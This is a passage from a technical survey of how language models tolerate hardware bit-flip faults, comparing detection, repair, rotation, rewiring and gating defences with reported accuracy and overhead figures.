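If corrupted weights get past these protections, an operator may notice only that the answers have become worse. Reloading the whole model would repair them, but moving that much data can take a long time. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) searches for the damaged part instead.

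When a clean copy of the model is available, one recovery method is to run both models on the same inputs and compare the token vectors after each block. The vectors diverge sharply at the damaged block. The method then compares the parts of that block, uses short digital fingerprints to find the tensor that differs, and checks that tensor weight by weight. For a model with 16 blocks, this reduces the weight comparisons from about 1.9 billion to 17 million. Replacing the damaged tensor restored normal accuracy in every test.

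Without a clean copy of the weights, they multiply one block's contribution to the residual path by factors between 0.6 and 1.4 and measure how much the model's error changes. Scaling a damaged block changes the error much more than scaling a healthy one. They can't recover the damaged block's weights, so they set its whole contribution to zero.

The test used 8-bit models, each with one flipped bit chosen for its large effect. On a broad knowledge test, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 61 to 3.2 percent, and removing the damaged block brought it back to 51 percent. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 69 to 3.9 percent and returned to 56 percent. Both models regained more than 80 percent of their original scores but stayed at least 10 points below them.

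A model can survive losing a whole block, even though losing a few neurons can destroy it, because neighbouring blocks often do similar work and most blocks don't create massive activations. Karamat and colleagues damaged blocks 3, 5, 9 and 12 of the smaller model and 3, 9, 15 and 28 of the larger one. They didn't test the first blocks, where massive activations often appear. Removing a block that creates these activations could do as much harm as the fault.

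*LM-Fix* (Karamat et al., 2025) recovers the original weights without a full clean copy. It regularly runs a fixed test input through the model and compares the result with a stored one. If they differ, it finds the affected rows and columns and calculates the original weights from a small amount of redundant data. This takes up to 5 percent more memory. Bit flips that barely change the test result can go unnoticed, including some that would matter for other inputs.

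Karamat and colleagues also describe a method for image transformers that replaces the lowest bit of each weight with a parity bit and sets any weight that fails the check to zero. It kept accuracy above 85 percent up to a fault rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. MSET's limit was similar, but it was measured on a different test. Setting a faulty weight to zero may therefore be almost as good as restoring its correct value for ordinary weights, though a super weight would still need the correct value.

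### Comparing the methods

The overheads below come from different models and hardware, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Faults corrected | Extra computation | Extra memory | Accuracy without faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATTNChecker | One computation error per section of attention | 7% per training step | A few sums per matrix | Unchanged |
| FT-Transformer | Computation errors in attention | 4.7% to detect, 9.1% to correct | A few sums per row | Unchanged |
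| Recomputing | Temporary computation errors | One more run after each detected error | None | Unchanged |
| Triplicating 1% of weights | Errors in those weights | A vote for each triplicated weight | 2% | Unchanged |
| Standard memory code | One flipped bit per line | Done in hardware | 7% or 12.5% | Unchanged |
| MSET | Top exponent bit of stored weights | A vote for each weight | None | No measurable loss |
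| FlipGuard | Top exponent bit of stored weights | 22% more fine-tuning time | None | Not reported |
| BitFlipScope, clean copy | Stored weight errors | A search after the fault | A copy of the model, which can be on disk | Unchanged |
| BitFlipScope, no copy | None, removes the damaged block | A search after the fault | None | Unchanged until a block is removed |

A system exposed to both kinds of fault needs at least two of these methods, such as a memory code for the weights and checksums for the arithmetic. Protecting against deliberate attacks requires more than that. MSET stores all three copies of a top exponent bit in the same weight, so an attacker who can flip two chosen bits can change the majority value.

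## Spreading the load so that no single neuron is critical

Detecting and repairing faults does not remove the model's weak points. An engineer can instead change the network before any fault occurs, so that losing or corrupting one value has little effect. The simplest change is a rotation, which spreads a large value over many channels without altering the model's output.

### Rotating one large value into many smaller ones

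An orthogonal matrix Q rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, and its transpose Qᵀ reverses the operation. A linear layer can therefore compute the same result from rotated inputs and counter-rotated weights:

Y = XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The normalized 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix Q has rows ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1). It rotates the token vector (8, 0, 0, 0) to (4, 4, 4, 4), which halves the largest value but keeps the length at √(4 × 4²) = 8. With n channels, an isolated value x becomes ±x/√n in each channel, so a massive activation of 2,600 in a model with 4,096 channels shrinks to a magnitude of about 41.

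The layer multiplies a weight error by the weight's input, so before the rotation, an error of size E in the first weight changes the output by 8E, and an error in any of the other three has no effect. After the rotation, an error of size E in any of the four changes the output by 4E. Rotation therefore lowers the largest output error by making more weights moderately sensitive, but the mean squared error over the four positions stays at 16E². This helps a network that tolerates many moderate errors but collapses from a single large one.

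Rotation should also make zeroing safer. Setting the 8 to zero in the original vector removes everything, but setting the first entry of the rotated vector to zero leaves (0, 4, 4, 4), which rotates back to (6, −2, −2, −2). With 4,096 channels, zeroing one rotated entry would reduce the massive activation of 2,600 by only 0.6 and shift every other channel by 0.6. That shift is about three times the median value in Llama-2-7B, but the massive activation would barely change, so the attention sink should remain.

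Spreading helps much less when a fault can make a number enormous. In float16, if the top exponent bit flips in a weight of 0.02 that multiplies an input of 300, the output is off by about 393,000. Spreading the input over 4,096 channels reduces it to 4.7 in each channel, but the same flip still causes an error of about 6,100. The two main tests of rotation against hardware faults both use 8-bit integers, where this problem is smaller.

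### Zeroing and rotation in a low-voltage chip

*CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) combines zeroing with rotation to save energy in battery-powered robots and similar agents. Energy per operation is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from 0.9 to 0.75 volts saves about 31 percent. But at lower voltage some signals arrive late, which corrupts results, mostly in their high bits.

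The main test system plays the computer game Minecraft. A language model with 7.9 billion parameters, the planner, splits a task such as making an iron sword into subtasks. A controller with 61 million parameters then chooses each action. The planner began to fail at a bit error rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, while the controller began to fail only at about 10⁻⁴. This is partly because one bad plan misdirects hundreds of actions, while the controller can correct a bad action at the next step.

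The planner's layers also differ more in sensitivity than the controller's. Its attention output projections and down projections, which are followed by normalization, tolerated far fewer errors than its key layers. The controller has no comparable outliers, and its layers were about equally robust, so Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the combination of outliers and normalization. Their example compares two different statistics, though. An error raised the mean in the planner's normalization from 5.36 to 9.93, and the standard deviation in the controller's from 7.05 to 7.21.

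The first protection is a circuit that sets out-of-range results to zero. The chip multiplies 8-bit numbers but adds up the products in 24 bits, and error-free sums rarely use the highest bits. At the end of each column in the chip's multiplier array, a comparator checks the finished sum, and a switch replaces it with zero if it exceeds the largest valid result. This is range-guided drop in hardware, without a checksum. It works on an integer model because the errors occur in the 24-bit sum, before the chip reduces it to 8 bits. The circuit adds 0.08 percent to the chip's area and 0.10 percent to its power. At an error rate of 10⁻⁵ in the planner, it raised the success rate from 0 to 85 percent for making a wooden pickaxe and from 0 to 83 percent for a stone one.

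The circuit can't catch errors within the normal range, and outliers make that range wide. To narrow it, Xie and colleagues rotate the weights of the attention output and down projections by multiplying them by a Hadamard matrix, and build the inverse into the layers that receive the result. The normalization between these layers divides by the root mean square, which rotation doesn't change, so the rotation adds no time when the model runs. Without the circuit, rotation raised the planner's success rates by 43 and 40 percentage points at an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

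Xie and colleagues say that rotation works because it stops one error from skewing the normalization. This is probably not the whole explanation, because rotation preserves length, so an error of a given size changes the root mean square about as much as before. More likely, rotation makes the errors smaller. It narrows the range of the layer's outputs, so the conversion to 8 bits caps large errors at a lower value, and the zeroing circuit can use a tighter bound.

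The two protections work much better together. With both, the planner made a stone pickaxe in 85.6 percent of attempts at an error rate of 10⁻², compared with 90.4 percent at 10⁻⁶. If the rate applies to each bit of a 24-bit sum, about one result in five contained an error at 10⁻².

A third technique adjusts the controller's voltage during the task. A very small network uses the current image and subtask to predict how strongly the controller will favor one action. The technique lowers the voltage when many actions would work, as in searching for trees, and raises it when the action must be exact, as in chopping one down.

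At 0.75 volts, the unprotected system almost never completed any of eight tasks. Zeroing restored 71 percent of the normal success rate on average, and adding rotation raised this to 97 percent. Xie and colleagues then looked for the lowest voltage that kept success rates normal. Zeroing alone saved 11.1 percent of the energy used for computation. Rotation added 18.8 percentage points and adaptive voltage another 10.7, bringing the average saving to 40.6 percent. For the whole chip, which also uses energy for memory access, the saving was 29.5 to 37.3 percent. These figures come from simulations of the chip's layout.

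The abstract also claims a 35.0 percent saving over earlier methods, which is the result for the wooden pickaxe. The saving for the stone pickaxe was 33.8 percent. Xie and colleagues assume error-free memory, so their results don't apply to damaged weights.

### One outlier channel in OPT-125M

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how weight errors affect OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, with its weights stored as 8-bit integers. They flipped each weight bit with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴, or about 200,000 flips per run. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most of the 500 runs, but it exceeded 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst.

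They then narrowed down the flips in representative collapses and replayed the remaining ones separately. A single flip was enough to reproduce a collapse, and the responsible weights all read from channel 706. In one layer, this channel reaches a value of about 6, while the surrounding channels mostly stay within ±0.2. Flipping the top bit of one weight there raised perplexity from 25 to 2,480. A single flip can therefore make an integer model collapse, even though no flip can make its weights enormous.

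If a single flip caused each of the 26 collapses, the failure rate implies that roughly 180 of the model's 680 million weight bits can each ruin it alone. A random flip would then have about a one in four million chance of hitting one of them.

Liu and Chen found similar bits in two larger models. Flipping a single bit raised perplexity from 5.18 to 21,800 in Llama-2-7B and from 6.13 to 428,000 in Qwen2.5-7B. Both damaged weights read from the channel with the largest values in their layer. This is evidence that the weights where a flip ruins the model read from outlier channels. It doesn't show that flips in most weights reading from those channels would ruin the model, because these two flips were identified by the damage they caused.

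Their defence rotates the inputs of each linear layer and mixes the largest channels most thoroughly. It first records each channel's largest value on ordinary text and sorts the channels by it. It then mixes them in pairs:

(a, b) → ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

Each round of mixing doubles the number of channels that share a large value and divides that value by √2. Two rounds turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (5.7, 5.7, 0, 0) and then into (4, 4, 4, 4). Outlier channels go through every round, while ordinary channels can skip some, which saves time. Liu and Chen build the inverse rotation into the stored weights in advance, but the model must still rotate the inputs each time it runs.

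### Moving work to idle weights

Nazari, Makrani and colleagues (2024), in *Forget and Rewire*, share out the load without a rotation. Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 8, 0 and 5 through the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. Its value is

8 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.4 = 6

If the second input is nearly always close to zero, its weight does almost no work. The method "forgets" this weight, overwrites it with a copy of the first and sends half of the first input through each:

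4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.4 = 6

An error of 1 in the first weight now changes the result by 4 instead of 8. The same error in the weight of 0.4 changes the result by 5, so that weight, which used to be less important, is now the most sensitive. The largest change that an error of 1 in any single weight can cause is still smaller than before.

Unlike a rotation, this changes what the model computes, because the second input's contribution is missing whenever that input is not zero. With no faults present, accuracy fell by 0.1 points on handwritten digits and by 1.97 points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It fell further when Nazari and colleagues rewired more weights. The method increased model size by up to 9.3 percent, and finding the weights to rewire took between 9 and 237 hours.

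The protection depends a good deal on how much an attacker knows. In a model that classifies small images into 100 categories, an attacker who planned the flips on the original model needed 562 flips to do the damage that 108 did before the rewiring. An attacker who could compute gradients on the rewired model needed 370 instead of 89. In another test, an attacker who knew exactly how Nazari and colleagues had rewired the model needed only 1.68 times as many flips as before. Much of the benefit therefore comes from hiding the important weights, which does not help against random faults.

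Both this method and Rotated Robustness protect weights but not neuron outputs. If a fault changes the 8 itself, both halves are wrong. *CREATE* also protects neuron outputs. Its layers produce them already rotated, so a fault changes only one of many smaller values.

### A comparison under the same faults

Liu and Chen compared several defences on Qwen2.5-7B over 1,000 runs, using the same random flips for each defence. One was a plain Hadamard rotation, which mixes all channels equally. Another was RADAR, which keeps a short signature for each group of 512 weights and suppresses any group whose signature no longer matches.

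| Defence | Runs with perplexity above 100 | Worst perplexity | Extra time for the prompt | Extra time per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 32,500 | – | – |
| RADAR | 100% | 299,000 | 4.4% | 123.0% |
| Forget and Rewire | 0% | 11.38 | 433.6% | 117.8% |
| Plain Hadamard rotation | 0% | 8.39 | 22.7% | 5.6% |
| Rotated Robustness | 0% | 8.43 | 6.1% | 4.8% |

RADAR did far more harm than the faults. At this error rate, about 71 percent of the groups contain at least one flipped bit, so suppressing every damaged group would remove most of the model. RADAR might do better with a few isolated faults, the case it was designed for.

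The long running times for Forget and Rewire come from Liu and Chen's implementation. Nazari and colleagues measured far less extra time on much smaller models, for example 2.5 percent for their ImageNet classifier and 4 to 6 percent on a small embedded computer. They warned that models with billions of parameters would need optimized code.

The strongest evidence for rotation comes from Qwen2.5-7B, where 34 of 1,000 unprotected runs failed. Liu and Chen also tested three other models, but only one or two unprotected runs failed in each, so the lack of failures with rotation is little evidence that it helped. The worst perplexities for these models are more informative. In Llama-2-7B, rotation lowered the worst perplexity from 934 to 6.36.

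Rotation prevents the rare collapses but not the ordinary damage. In Qwen2.5-7B, the worst run with rotation still had a perplexity 38 percent above the fault-free value of 6.13. This is to be expected, since rotation reduces the largest errors but leaves the average error unchanged.

Rotation also helped against attackers who search for the most damaging bits. Without protection, perplexity in eight models exceeded 100 after 2 to 18 bit flips. With Forget and Rewire, it did so after at most 46. With Rotated Robustness, OPT-125M withstood 79 flips, Qwen2.5-0.5B withstood 99, and the other six models withstood all 100 flips. A plain Hadamard rotation did worse on the three smallest models but equally well on the five larger ones, so for large models the more selective mixing in Rotated Robustness mainly saves time.

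Liu and Chen also assigned the same amounts of mixing to randomly chosen channels. With this random assignment, Llama-2-7B's perplexity after 100 targeted flips was 181,000, compared with 5.31 when the outliers received the most mixing. Spreading the outliers evidently matters much more than the total amount of mixing.

The rotation seems to have little effect on fault-free accuracy. It is mathematically exact, but rounding the rotated weights to 8 bits changes them slightly. The protected Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.20 even after 30 targeted flips, so the loss from rounding alone must be tiny.

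The defence doesn't cover word embeddings, normalization parameters or the scale factors that convert the integers back into ordinary numbers. A faulty scale factor changes a whole group of weights at once, and spreading the inputs wouldn't prevent that.

### Evening out weights or activations

A rotation can even out the activations or the weights, and the best rotation for one may not suit the other. In *OptRot*, Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman (2025) look for rotations that minimize the sum of the fourth powers of the weights. Since a rotation preserves the sum of squares, this measure is lowest when the weights are equal in size. For example, the weights (8, 0, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 4, 4) have the same sum of squares, but their fourth powers add up to 4,096 and 1,024 respectively.

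Their aim is to store models in fewer bits, not to resist faults. The learned rotations beat Hadamard rotations when only the weights had 4 bits, but did worse when the activations had 4 bits too. Gadhikar and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between suiting the weights and suiting the activations. An engineer protecting against weight errors should probably prioritize the activations, because they multiply the error.

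### Training a model without outliers

Rotation spreads a massive activation over many channels, but the model still depends on it. A different design can remove the need for it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, add a gate to the output Y of each attention head:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW_g)

Here X is the layer's input, W_g holds the gate's learned weights, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. A head with nothing useful to add can close its gate instead of relying on a sink. The table shows results for several kinds of gate in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters. The largest value is an average over the layers.

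| Gate | Largest value | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate for each head and channel | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 286 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |

Unlike Forget and Rewire, gating improves the model when there are no faults. The score on a broad knowledge test rose from 58.8 to 60.8 percent, and the gate added less than 2 percent to the running time. The extra parameters don't explain the gain, since the best gate added 201 million, while adding 400 million parameters as extra experts lowered perplexity only to 5.964.

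The gate has to respond to the input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that gates based on the token's current vector nearly eliminated massive activations, while fixed gates and gates based only on position or token identity left the attention sinks strong. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that the evidence for gating comes from a 15-billion-parameter model and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, which don't match the architectures and text lengths now in use.

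Gating replaces one value that many heads rely on with a large number of gates that each matter much less. A faulty gate can block a useful output or let an irrelevant one through, but its value can never exceed 1. The best gate's value averaged 0.116, so it would shrink a typical error from the value layers to about 12% of its size. That would help little against a flipped exponent bit. Qiu and colleagues didn't inject hardware faults, so the effect on fault tolerance is still a prediction.

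Gating has to be part of the model from the start of training, or close to it. For existing models, *S2D* (2026) proposes Selective Spectral Decay, which suppresses outliers during fine-tuning or in a separate step afterwards and reportedly maintains accuracy. Among the three image models the paper compares, those with more extensive pre-training have larger outliers. If this holds for language models, longer training may make them more dependent on a few values. Like *OptRot*, the method is meant for storing models in fewer bits, and its effect on fault tolerance is unknown.

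### Fine-tuning with injected faults

Engineers can also train a model to tolerate faults by injecting them during fine-tuning. *ReaLM* rates this approach as prohibitively resource-intensive and hard to scale, and Xie and colleagues call retraining impractical for the large models in their agents. These assessments may be too pessimistic for low-memory fine-tuning, since FlipGuard took only 22 percent longer than ordinary fine-tuning.

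The small benefit of fine-tuning with random flips is a bigger problem than its downsides. In the GPT-2 experiment with FlipGuard, it recovered only 10 percent of the lost accuracy when 1 percent of the weights had a flipped bit, and 32 percent when 10 percent of the weights did.

Training with random faults also does little to prepare a model for the rare faults that do the most damage. If about 180 bits in OPT-125M are fatal when flipped, a training step with one random flip would almost never hit one. Even with 200,000 flips per step, only about one step in twenty would. The model would mostly learn to tolerate errors that already do it little harm. To lower the peak sensitivity, engineers would have to target the injected faults at weights that take input from outlier channels, and check that accuracy without faults doesn't suffer.
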